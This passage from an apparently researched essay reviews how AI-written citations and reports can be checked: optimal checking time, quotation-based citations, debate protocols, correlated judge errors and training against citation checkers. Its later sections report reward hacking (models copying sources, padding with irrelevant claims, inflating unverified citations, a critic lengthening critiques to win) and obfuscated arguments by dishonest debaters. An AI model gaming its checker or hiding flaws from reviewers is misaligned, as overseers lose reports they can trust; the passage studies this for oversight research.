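Reviewers may not need to inspect every flag. Huang and colleagues replayed their experiment as if the experts had reviewed only a random share of their disagreements with the AI agents. After three rounds, accuracy on the known-answer claims was 76.2% when they reviewed a quarter of the disagreements, 85.3% for half, 89.5% for three quarters and 90.9% for all of them. Reviewing three quarters instead of all of them produced only two fewer correct labels out of 143, although the experts had three rounds to come across the same error.

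### When checking stops paying

Reviewers can use these methods to choose which claims to check, but they also have to decide how long to keep looking. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models that decision.

In the model, an AI system writes a draft that contains a serious error with probability *q*, and a worker checks it for *V* minutes. If there is an error, the worker takes κ minutes on average to find it, and the chance of still not having found it after *V* minutes is e^(−*V*/κ). Repairing an error takes *R* minutes. An error that escapes costs someone *c* minutes later. The expected total, leaving out the fixed time for writing the draft, is

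*V* + *qR* + *q*(*c* − *R*)e^(−*V*/κ).

Each extra minute of checking adds one minute to the first term and reduces the last term by *q*(*c* − *R*)e^(−*V*/κ)/κ. The worker should continue until that saving falls to one minute, which happens when

*q*e^(−*V*/κ) = κ/(*c* − *R*).

The left side is the share of drafts that go out with an error. The right side depends only on how long errors take to find and what they cost, and the writer's error rate doesn't appear in it. Lijo calls this value *q*†. Solving for the checking time gives

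*V* = κ ln(*q*/*q*†).

If *q* is already below *q*†, even the first minute of checking isn't worth the time, and the worker should send the draft out unchecked.

In Lijo's example, an error takes five minutes to find and ten to repair, and loses ten hours if it escapes, so *q*† is 5/(600 − 10), or about 0.85%.

| Drafts with an error | Best checking time | Drafts sent out with an error |
|---|---|---|
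| 20% | 15.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 5% | 8.9 minutes | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | 0.5% |

A more accurate writer therefore saves the worker time, but it doesn't reduce the number of errors that reach readers until its error rate drops below 0.85%. For example, when drafts improve from 20% wrong to 2% wrong, the worker saves over eleven minutes per draft, but readers receive as many errors as before.

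The threshold applies to whole drafts. If a 200-claim report counted as one draft and errors in its claims were independent, checking would be worthwhile unless fewer than about one claim in 23,000 were wrong. It makes more sense to apply the formula to each claim separately. The threshold then depends heavily on the stakes. With the same search and repair times, a claim whose error would waste only 30 minutes isn't worth checking unless it has at least a 25% chance of being wrong.

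The result assumes that a draft has at most one serious error, that repairs never introduce new ones, and that there are no false alarms. It also assumes that the worker knows the true error rate and sets the checking time in advance. If the worker instead stops at the first error found, 0.84% of drafts go out with a serious error when the writer errs 2% of the time and 0.60% when it errs 30% of the time, so slightly more errors get through when the writer is better. The escape rate also varies under other search patterns.

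The worker also has to take into account the ten hours lost to a missed error, even if someone else loses them. This is probably the least realistic assumption, because someone who never hears about the errors they miss has little reason to check.

Before skipping the check, a team also needs evidence that the error rate is below the threshold. By the sampling formula, it would have to check 352 drafts in a row without finding an error to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.85%.

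### A reviewer with the wrong error rate

A worker who thinks the writer is better than it is will stop checking too early. With the numbers above, someone who underestimates a high error rate tenfold spends about 12 fewer minutes on each draft but loses about 33 minutes overall once the extra errors are counted. Overestimating the rate tenfold loses only about 7 minutes, so it is safer to trust the writer too little than too much.

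Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each draft was a short brief with nine figures from the financial filings of three companies, and some drafts contained one planted error, such as a figure from the wrong quarter. The reviewer could look up one line of a filing at a time. It was told to count each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours, so checking all nine figures saved time on average whenever more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error.

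In the main comparison, 12 of 40 drafts (30%) had an error. The reviewer caught all 12 when its instructions gave the true error rate. When they gave 3%, it made about seven fewer lookups per draft, checked nothing in 29 of the 40 drafts, and missed 9 of the 12 errors. By the time values in its instructions, it saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but lost 135 minutes to missed errors.

Warning the reviewer to treat the stated 3% rate as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 drafts, it called the rate unverified and then checked nothing, and it missed seven errors. Whenever it did look up a line that exposed an error, it corrected the figure, so the false rate made it check less often but didn't make it worse at recognising errors.

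The reviewer was mostly following its instructions, since a full check isn't worthwhile at 3%. But a single lookup would still have been worthwhile, because one lookup caught about a third of the planted errors. Even with true rates, 96% of its reviews checked either nothing or everything, whereas under the model, checking should increase gradually. The experiment supports the warning about overtrust, at least for one AI model. It couldn't test the more surprising result, that better writers leave the escape rate unchanged, because nine lookups always found the error.

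The drafting model, Claude Haiku 5.5, made no errors of its own in 140 briefs. By the sampling rule, this puts its error rate below about 2.1%, which is low enough to skip a full check at these prices.

### Checking claims in groups

A system can check several claims at once instead of checking fewer. The cheaper version of DeepFact-Eval groups related claims so that they share searches and documents. Huang and colleagues call the resulting loss of accuracy minor, but their precision and recall figures imply that almost all of it came from missed errors.

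| Claims checked together | Cost per claim | Accuracy | Supported claims rejected | Unsupported claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.16 | 83.4% | 12% | 23% |
| 5 | $0.30 | 77.9% | 12% | 38% |
| 10 | $0.21 | 76.3% | 11% | 44% |

In a 200-claim report with 30 unsupported claims, the ungrouped version would miss about 7 errors and groups of ten would miss about 13. Rechecking the flagged claims wouldn't recover the missed errors, because the grouped checker had accepted them. Grouping may miss more errors because the agent finds enough about a group's shared topic to make every claim in it look plausible, but doesn't look for the detail that would refute one of them.

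Going from single claims to groups of five causes most of the loss. A reviewer who can't afford to check every claim separately could check only the critical ones that way. Checking 20 critical claims one at a time and the other 180 in groups of ten would cost about $61, compared with $232 for checking all 200 separately.

Readers can also share the work of checking. One proposal is to publish the results of each inspection so that others can reuse them (You). If the first of fifty readers records the passage that supports a claim, the other forty-nine can confirm it in seconds. If the first reader records only a verdict, the others save even more time but repeat any mistake the first reader made.

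### Exact quotations

In Lijo's model, making errors faster to find reduces the share of drafts that go out with errors, which a better writer can't do. If an error takes one minute to find instead of five, that share falls from 0.85% to 0.17%. For a writer that errs in 10% of drafts, the best checking time also falls, from about 12 minutes to 4. Writers can shorten the search by pointing readers to the exact words that support each claim.

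*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, an early system of this kind built on a DeepMind language model. It answered each question with a claim and a quotation. After a little training, the model copied quotations perfectly about 75% of the time, so the program restricted it to words that matched the source whenever it was quoting. People judged 80% of its answers to one set of factual questions to be both plausible and supported, and 67% of its answers to questions that needed an explanation. These figures rose to 90% and 80% when it declined to answer the third of questions on which its confidence was lowest.

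The method guarantees that the quoted words appear in the source, but not that they represent it fairly. The county's notice reads "On 1 June the county closed the bridge to lorries". A writer could leave out the last two words and quote the rest to support a claim that the bridge closed to all traffic. Menick and colleagues found that their model sometimes chose misleading evidence even from authoritative sources. The source itself can also be wrong.

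### Choosing the evidence before writing

GopherCite wrote its claim first and its quotation second, so it could settle on an answer and then look for words to match. Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, reversed the order:

1. The model selects short passages from the sources.
2. It groups them, with one group for each planned sentence.
3. It writes each sentence from its group, and those passages become the citation.

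The table compares this with a model that cited whole documents while it wrote. An entailment model judged how many sentences had support, and the table also shows how much cited text a reader would have to read for each sentence. The last row shows a variant that plans and writes the sentences in a single step.

| Method | Summaries: supported | Summaries: cited text | Answers: supported | Answers: cited text |
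|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citing whole documents | 88.7% | 844 tokens | 49.8% | 2,153 tokens |
| Evidence first | 79.5% | 93 tokens | 78.7% | 65 tokens |
| Evidence first, combined steps | 72.8% | 75 tokens | 89.3% | 48 tokens |

Choosing the evidence first gave much shorter citations and much better support in answers to questions. Support fell by 9 to 16 points in summaries of several documents. The comparison is a little unfair to short citations, because a whole document is more likely to contain the supporting words. Human fact-checkers took about half as long with the short citations.

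Every sentence in the three-step version comes with passages that the model selected before writing it. But the sentence can still contain details that aren't in those passages, because the model's input also includes the text around them, and it could take a detail from there or from its training.

### Pointers to passages

Commercial systems now offer citations to single sentences. In January 2025 Anthropic launched such a feature for developers who supply their own documents. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic's new Citations API*, warns that a model given the right documents may still answer from its training or invent details. According to Anthropic's *Citations*, the software splits each document into sentences and the model marks which ones it is citing. A program then copies the cited text from the document, so the model doesn't have to retype quotations.

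Anthropic guarantees that each citation contains a valid pointer to one of the supplied documents, so a citation can't point to an invented source as long as the developer supplies real ones. The guide also describes the cited passages as the ones "that support each claim", but the guarantee doesn't cover this, because the model chooses the passage and can choose one that doesn't support the claim. Anthropic also doesn't guarantee that every claim gets a citation. When a developer asks the model to extract a list of facts, the guide advises checking that each one has a value and a citation.

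| Method | What it guarantees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Exact quotation | The quoted words are in the source | Whether the quotation leaves out something important |
| Evidence chosen first | The cited passages existed before the sentence did | Whether the sentence says more than they do |
| Pointers to passages | The passage is in a supplied document | Whether it supports the claim, and whether every claim has one |

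All three methods deal well with sources that don't exist, but most failures in current reports come from real pages that don't support the claim. The methods help mainly by making those failures faster to find. In the earlier example of a report with 400 citations to long sources, reading the full source for every citation took a person 200 hours. Reading only a 50-token passage for each would take one hour.

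That hour wouldn't be enough to catch a quotation taken out of context. If the reader also covers about 500 tokens around each passage, the total rises to 11 hours, still a small fraction of 200. Even then, the reader would miss a correction at the far end of the page, so critical claims may need a full reading.

Passage-level citations also make it less work to reject a claim, because the reviewer doesn't have to search a whole page for support that may not be there. If a report cites one sentence for a £4 million repair bill and the figure isn't in it, the reviewer can send the claim back at once. The writer then has to find the right passage or drop the claim. Some of these claims will have support elsewhere on the page, but the writer is better placed than the reviewer to look for it.

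### Recording the argument

Pointers don't help much when a conclusion depends on several claims and an unstated assumption. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (Ma, 2026) proposes that authors publish a "blueprint" with each paper, a diagram that links every claim to its evidence and assumptions. The idea comes from mathematics, where large teams divide a long proof into small statements and a computer checks each one. Most research has no such automatic test, so a person or a model would still have to judge each link.

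In a blueprint of the report on Ellwick Bridge, the claims that the bridge had cracks and that it was closed to lorries would each link to the county's notice. The claim that the cracks caused the closure would need its own link, and a reviewer would see at once that this claim rested on an assumption. Reviewers could divide the links among themselves or attach an objection to a single claim. Ma's prototype also warns the author automatically when a claim marked as supported has nothing supporting it.

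Ma hypothesizes that this would save readers time, and suggests measuring how long blueprints take to write and whether reviewers find more errors with them. A language model can also produce a convincing blueprint for a bad argument. A reviewer could check each false link because it would be a specific statement, but a reviewer who trusted the diagram might check less, as Lijo's AI reviewer did when its instructions made the writer look reliable.

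## What does this imply for supervising more capable AI?

Scalable oversight means supervising AI work that is too large or too difficult for people to check directly. Most proposals for it assume that evaluating work is easier than producing it. Citation checking is a useful test of this assumption because researchers have measured how much effort it takes and how often it fails. The assumption holds well for a claim that depends on one passage but poorly for a claim about what a report left out.

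### Is evaluation easier than production?

In his talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Jan Leike, a safety researcher who previously worked at OpenAI, states the assumption that evaluation is easier than generation. If so, a person evaluating an AI's work has an easier job than the AI that did it, and an AI assistant can make the person's job easier still. The assistant's output is also an evaluation, so it should be easier to check than the original work, and people can use further assistants to help check it. Leike hopes to use this method to supervise AI systems that do alignment research.

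Leike's own evidence was mixed. At OpenAI, his team trained a model to point out bugs in code, and it missed fewer planted bugs than ordinary ChatGPT. But when people used the model to decide whether programs were correct, their accuracy improved too little to rule out chance.

The AI researcher Jason Wei draws a different conclusion from the same idea in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. His "verifier's law" is that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. A task suits training if people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks quality, and solutions can be ranked. Wei adds that checking isn't always easier than producing. For example, fact-checking an essay may take longer than writing it.

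John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, objects that the intuition comes from a special class of problems called NP, whose solutions are quick to check. Sudoku is one example. Most computer scientists believe that some NP problems are much harder to solve than to check, but Wentworth argues that this only shows checking is easier than solving when checking is easy to begin with. His counterexample is the task of writing a computer program that eventually stops. Anyone can write one, but no method can tell, for every possible program, whether it will stop.

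One reply is that a reviewer can send back any program that doesn't obviously stop. Similarly, a customer who orders a pile of sand more than six inches tall can refuse one so close to six inches that measuring it takes precise instruments, and ask for a taller one. Another reply is that whoever did the work should also supply a proof (or, outside mathematics, reasons and citations), so that the reviewer has only those to check.

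Defenders of the objection answer that an adversary would look for flaws that seem fine to the reviewer, who would then have to rule out every possible flaw. The optimists would again use AI, this time to find the flaws, because a security hole in software is hard to find but usually easy to confirm once someone points it out. However, fixing every flaw that an AI reports doesn't show that none remain. The optimists asked for an example of a flaw that stays hard to confirm even after someone points it out. The defenders replied that people would rarely notice such flaws even if they were common.

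Citation checking gives some support to both sides. The specialists who missed at least a quarter of the planted errors in deep research reports agreed that nearly all of them were errors once the researchers explained the changes. Confirming an error was therefore much easier than finding it. But no similar explanation could have shown them that a report had no errors left.

### Too hard to check, or too much to check?

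Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that discussions of scalable oversight focus too much on work that people could never understand. He expects a more common problem to be that an AI takes far too many actions for people to review each one thoroughly, even though they could evaluate any single action given enough time. A developer then has to limit how much review each action gets, and that limit determines how subtle a flaw reviewers can catch. The purpose of scalable oversight is to get better reviews from the same amount of human time.

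On this view, the best use of a fixed budget may change as models improve. If larger models learn from fewer examples, developers could spend much more on reviewing each one. Slow reviews may also delay agents that need approval before they act.

Most citation checking fits Shlegeris's description. A person can compare one claim with one page in minutes, but a first pass through 200 claims took specialists the equivalent of a week or more. Wentworth's objection applies to fewer claims, but they include some of the most important ones in a report.

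| Claim | What would settle it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| The county closed Ellwick Bridge to lorries in June. | One passage | Quantity |
| Lorry traffic in the county fell by a tenth after the closure. | A few figures and a calculation | Quantity |
| The closure caused the fall in traffic. | A judgment based on several sources | Both |
| No other bridge in the county has a lorry ban. | A complete list, if one exists | Ruling out every exception |
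| The report leaves out nothing that would change its conclusion. | No single passage | Ruling out every omission |

How hard a subject is doesn't determine how hard it is to check a claim about it. A reviewer may easily check a claim about quantum chemistry if the cited paper states it directly, yet may find it impossible to settle a claim about local bridges.

### A debate over one citation

Debate is a proposal for reducing the judge's work. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person (or a weaker AI) decides between them. Each debater has a reason to find flaws in the other's case, so the judge can concentrate on the points in dispute.

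Imagine that a report states, "Engineers have cleared Ellwick Bridge to carry 40-tonne lorries," and cites a 90-page engineering study. At 400 words a page, the study would take about two and a half hours to read. A debate over the citation could go like this:

1. The defender quotes page 12: "With the new cables, the bridge can carry lorries of up to 40 tonnes."
2. The critic quotes page 71: "All load limits assume a strengthened eastern pier. That work has not begun."
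3. A program confirms that both quotations appear in the study.
4. The defender can reply with another passage, such as a later note that the work on the pier is complete. In this case there is no such note.
5. The judge reads the two quotations and rejects the claim, because the study clears the bridge only on a condition that the county hasn't met.

The judge has read fewer than 40 words of the study. An ordinary checker that retrieved only page 12 would probably have accepted the claim.

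If the critic had found no qualifier, the judge would have accepted the claim partly because of the critic's silence. That silence is good evidence only if the critic searched well and would have gained by finding something. In a debate, the judge therefore has to assess the critic's ability and incentives instead of checking whether anything in these 90 pages undermines the claim. People can test a critic's ability in advance by planting qualifiers for it to find.

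### What the theory guarantees

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) proves that the number of human judgments doesn't have to grow with the length of the work. In its simplest protocol, one AI writes out every step toward its answer, a rival names one step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the work takes *T* steps, an honest debater needs roughly *T* log *T* steps to win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The protocol is "doubly efficient" because it keeps the work manageable for both the honest debater and the judge.

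The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The debaters can write the work out in steps that people could check if they had enough time.
- The debaters can accurately predict how people would judge each step.
- Human judgment counts as the correct answer, so the theorem gives no protection against mistakes that people make systematically.
- Training actually produces the honest strategy. The theorem shows only that a winning one exists.

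People often disagree, so a second theorem treats a judgment as the share of people who would answer yes. The paper's example is a literature review on whether caffeine helps students learn. One debater excludes a study and estimates that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in it. If the other debater objects, the question goes to human raters, and the first debater wins if the share of raters who find a clear flaw is close enough to three quarters.

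This version requires the final answer to be stable when those shares change slightly. The number of human judgments grows with *K*², where *K* measures how sensitive the answer is, but not with the length of the review. With the constants in the published protocol, settling one challenged step takes about 20 million sampled judgments even when *K* is 1. The theorem describes how the number of judgments grows, and nobody could run the protocol with those constants.

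A later paper, *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), shows that the judge needs to inspect at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits of a debate if a circuit with *s* simple logical operations can compute the answer. For a million operations, that is 23 bits. The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited ability and a judge who makes no mistakes. Deciding whether a passage supports a sentence also takes a person far more work than reading one bit.

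A dishonest debater with ordinary computing power can also use what researchers call an obfuscated argument, a long argument that it can produce quickly but whose flaw the honest debater can't find in a reasonable time. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) offers a protocol for arguments that can still hold when their parts contain small errors. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol with stronger guarantees, and its example is close to citation checking.

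In their example, a claim counts as true if most of the published papers on the subject are correct and support it. If an AI says that 60 of the 90 papers on a subject support a false claim, at most 45 really do, so at least 15 of the 60 are wrongly listed. Checking one of the 60 at random has at least a 25% chance of exposing an error, and checking ten different ones raises that minimum to about 96%.

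If the AI instead reported support from 50 papers out of 99, one wrongly listed paper would be enough to reverse the majority, and a random check would find it only 2% of the time. The protocol therefore lets the opponent object that the argument is too sensitive to small errors. If the objection is correct, the AI that made the argument loses, even if its claim is true.

Li, Xun and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a number, ρ, which is 4 in the first case. If the papers' own claims must also be broken down, the chance of reaching a false claim falls to about 1/ρ*ᵈ* after *d* levels, or 1 in 64 after three levels at ρ = 4. They prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can use human judgment only by asking for verdicts.

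The rule against sensitive arguments makes sense when evidence is uncertain, but it excludes many arguments. A conclusion that requires 20 separate claims to all be true has a sensitivity of 20, and many reports reach their conclusions through chains like this.

### Debate experiments with quoted evidence

When one person decides whether to accept a model's report, no opponent objects to it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares this situation to "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for an answer. Consultancy is the usual baseline in debate experiments, and in most of them the adviser defends the wrong answer half the time.

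The early experiments gave debaters long science-fiction stories that the judges could not read. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), human debaters could reveal short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. The judges were right more often with debate than with a single human adviser, and they needed only 61% as much quoted text. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate no longer had an advantage over a single adviser.

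Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, then got good results with AI debaters and a similar quotation tool. Making the debaters more persuasive raised the judges' accuracy, while making a single adviser more persuasive lowered it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended the comparison to mathematics, coding and logic. Debate again did better than an adviser who argued for a randomly assigned side.

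Two later studies used real-world claims. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o argued about COVID-19 claims and cited reference sources. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 argued about unfamiliar developments in science and technology. The arrows in the table show the judges' accuracy before and after these arguments.

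| Study | Judges | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | 74% | 84% |
| Khan, Hughes and colleagues | People | 78% | 88% |
| Khan, Hughes and colleagues | AI models | 54% | 76% |
| Rahman and colleagues | People | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | People | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |

The last result is weak evidence of a benefit, because 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing. Judges chose between two statements, so guessing would score 50%, and the percentages are consistent with a group of only 92 people. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the p-value for that rise is 1.0, so it is not evidence of an effect.

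Of the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% after reading the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9% after reading them, though its drop could be due to chance.

In the story experiments, part of the benefit of debate came from showing judges evidence they couldn't otherwise see. Someone checking a citation can usually open the page, so the main benefit would be saving time. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied judges who could see the whole coding or logic problem. Debate helped in three of five pairings of AI debater and AI judge. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the judge tended to summarise the objections without testing them.

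They also found that a single critique gave nearly all of the benefit and further rounds added nothing measurable. If this carries over to citations, a critic that quotes one qualifier would be almost as useful as a full debate and take much less work. But in the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, workers who saw two opposing AI arguments about a sentence did no better than those without help. The quotations and the critic's skill probably matter more than having two sides.

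### When the writer and the checker share a blind spot

An AI checker is least useful when it makes the same mistakes as the writer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that this can inflate scores when one model grades another's answers, because the judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would give the same one. Judges therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company or family.

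Using checkers from different companies doesn't eliminate correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judge models. The correlation was higher among the most accurate judges, even when they came from different companies.

A correlation of 0.21 sounds small, but it reduces the value of a second opinion. If two checkers each miss 20% of unsupported claims and their misses are independent, both will miss 4%. With a correlation of 0.21, both will miss

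0.2² + 0.21 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 7.4%.

In a report with 30 unsupported claims, about two, rather than one, would get past both checkers. By a standard formula for averaging correlated measurements, ten such judges provide about as much information as three and a half independent ones.

A different type of checker may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared general language models with models built for making decisions. When the specialised model was confident but wrong, the language models nearly always made the same error. The study couldn't distinguish between several possible explanations, including shared training and disagreement among the human raters who set the standard.

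Debate has the same weakness, because a critic that misreads a passage in the same way as the writer won't object to the error. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find which mistakes the judges share. For citations, these examples can be claims with known answers, provided they include the kinds of error the writer makes. Errors planted by another language model may leave out those that language models tend to overlook.

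### Training a writer to satisfy a checker

Using a checker only to grade finished reports doesn't change how the model that writes them behaves. But developers can also use the checker's scores to train that model with reinforcement learning, where the model produces many answers and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. The model may then learn to exploit the checker's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking.

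Developers already train research agents on citation scores. *DR Tulu* (2025) describes a reward for which a report is split into claims and a judge model compares each claim with the cited extracts. A claim scores 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. The reward also depends on whether each citation is relevant and matches an entry in the agent's collection of sources. The judge is given only the extracts, so it can't penalise the agent for ignoring a qualifier elsewhere on the page.

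The reward in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) gives 60% of its weight to the citations' content and 40% to their form. Under its instructions to the judge, a statement is fully supported if "most information" comes from the source and the wording is almost identical. A sentence with one wrong detail could therefore get full marks, and copying a sentence from the source would be the safest way to get them.

*Chaining the Evidence* (2026) also builds citations into its rewards. On a benchmark of research reports, its trained 30-billion-parameter model outscored several advanced agents built with proprietary data. But the benchmark graded comprehensiveness, insight, instruction following and readability, so the result doesn't show whether the cited sources supported the claims.

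Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, show what can happen when support itself is the reward. They trained models to answer questions from supplied passages and rewarded them for the share of sentences that a checker found supported. Let *a* be the support rate for sentences the model writes itself, *c* the rate for copied sentences, and ρ the share of sentences that it copies. The reward is then

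*R* = *a* + ρ(*c* − *a*).

If sources support 80% of the sentences the model writes itself and 95% of those it copies, copying half of its sentences raises the reward from 80% to 87.5%. Copying all of them raises it to 95%, even though the model's own writing hasn't become any more reliable.

The table shows how Qwen3.5-9B changed under this kind of training. The last column measures how many of the expected short answers appeared in the model's responses.

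| Training | Sentences supported | Words copied | Average length | Questions declined | Expected answers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 words | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Reward for support | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 words | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| With a penalty for drifting from the original model | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 words | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| With a penalty for copying | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 words | 64.5% | 20.2% |

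In every version, the support rate improved but the answers got worse. Penalising one shortcut pushed the model towards another. With the penalty for copying, it declined to answer nearly two thirds of the questions and wrote more sentences that added little to the question.

Their solution is to reward a sentence only if the model wrote it itself, it adds something to the question, and the passages support it. Across 20 combinations of model and question set, the median drop in the error rate of the model's own sentences was 38%, and the median increase in the number of supported ones was 46%. Checkers not used in training measured these gains, and human annotators confirmed the drop in errors. However, judge models rated the answers about equal overall to the original model's. The method still relies on a checker to decide what the passages support, and with longer training the model might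 learn to exploit that checker too.

Other rewards have produced other shortcuts. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), a model increased its reward by adding true but irrelevant claims. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a reward for legal reasoning raised the number of citations per answer about tenfold. All the case names, including *Boxx v. Long*, which appeared five times, passed the check on their form, but that check couldn't show whether the cases existed.

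Ordinary training may create a milder version of the same pressure. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, compared open models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. The rate of fabricated citations rose from 4.8% to 56.7%. Asking for citations greatly increased the rate in the assistant versions, but not in most of the originals. A scoring model that used only surface features of the citations scored the assistants' answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations.

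Naboulsi answers the title question with "possibly, but not proven". The assistants may invent citations simply because they follow instructions better and the instruction asks for citations. The direct test would be to change the reward during training, which Naboulsi didn't do. Pham and colleagues did, so their evidence that a citation reward can distort writing is stronger, although their models copied real text and didn't invent sources.

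Debate during training may reduce the problem. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the judge's scores rose while the model's answers got worse. With a critic trained to find errors, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one. A model trained with the correct answers reached 77.3%.

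In early runs without a word limit, the critic also learned to exploit the judge by writing longer and longer critiques, and it won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was wrong. A limit of up to 150 words fixed this but left less room for explanation. For citations, requiring the critic to quote the source might work better than a word limit, because it would restrict what the critic could invent.

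### Accurate citations that mislead

A writer can also mislead readers without a single bad citation. Suppose researchers have run 100 trials of a useless treatment, and each trial had a 5% chance of showing a benefit by accident. About five will show one. A report that accurately cites only those five will pass every citation check, but its conclusion that the treatment works will be false. Checking a larger share of the citations won't help, because none of them is wrong.

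The closest experimental evidence comes from experiments in which a single adviser chooses what to show. In the story experiments by Michael and colleagues, all the quotations were genuine, but 52% of the judges' errors with a single human adviser happened because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence. In the COVID-19 study by Rahman and colleagues, only 49% of the judges who started with the right answer still had it after a single AI adviser argued for the wrong one with cited sources.

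Those advisers were instructed to defend a wrong answer. A research agent usually is not, but it may select evidence in the same way if its first searches favour one side or the user's question assumes a conclusion.

If a critic finds one of the omitted trials, the judge can quickly decide whether it matters, just as with a quoted qualifier. But the critic may not find one. In 46% of the errors in the human debates, the debater with the right answer had missed an important argument or piece of evidence.

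The protocol from Li, Xun and colleagues has a related limitation. Sampling from the listed papers works only if the list is complete, or if the AI compiled it by a rule it couldn't manipulate. Otherwise the AI can pick papers that favor its claim, and even an honest vote among them will support it. Medical reviewers try to prevent this by publishing their search terms and inclusion rules before they start. A research agent could do the same, and a reviewer could rerun the search to see what the agent left out. The reviewer would then be checking whether the agent followed its stated rules, which is a narrower question than whether it omitted anything relevant.

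### What computer-checked proofs have that citations lack

Mathematics has a much better way to check long AI-written work. A program such as Lean can check a proof written in a formal language by confirming that each step follows from earlier ones under fixed rules. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how persuasive it sounds. Training a model to satisfy Lean is also much safer than training it to satisfy a citation checker because, apart from exploiting bugs in Lean, the only way to pass is to write a valid proof.

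Wei's five conditions help to show where citations fall short.

| Condition | Formal proof | One passage supports one claim | A report gives a fair picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| People agree on what is correct | Yes, given the rules | Usually, except in borderline cases | Often not |
| Each check is fast | Usually | Yes, if the writer points to the passage | No |
| Many checks can run at once | Yes | Yes | Only with AI judges |
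| The result tracks quality closely | Yes, for validity | Partly, since current checkers make many errors | Poorly |
| Solutions can be ranked | Only by averaging passes and failures | Yes, by share of supported claims | Only by graders' opinions |

Parts of a citation check can be as mechanical as a formal proof. A program can confirm that a quotation matches the source or that three numbers add up. But it can't settle whether "the county closed the bridge to lorries" supports "the bridge is unsafe for heavy vehicles", because ordinary language has no fixed rules for inferring one from the other.

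The mathematics of efficient proof checking doesn't carry over to ordinary reports either. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the PCP theorem allows a writer to encode a formal proof so that a reader can test it by looking at only three randomly chosen bits. The encoding spreads the effects of any error widely. In an ordinary report of 200 claims, one false claim stays in one place, and three random checks will miss it 98.5% of the time. The theorem also doesn't apply when a proof depends on human judgments that nobody can reduce to rules, which is why Brown-Cohen and colleagues turned to debate.

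Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its definitions, but a person still has to decide whether the formal statement means what the ordinary-language version claims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote a Lean proof of their own theorem about debates with uncertain human judgments. The Lean version differs from the published protocol in a few details, including the constants, and they tell readers to trust the Lean constants where the two disagree. Lean can't confirm that real people judge evidence like the random process in the theorem's definitions, so the proof, though valid, wouldn't support a report's claim that debate works with human judges.
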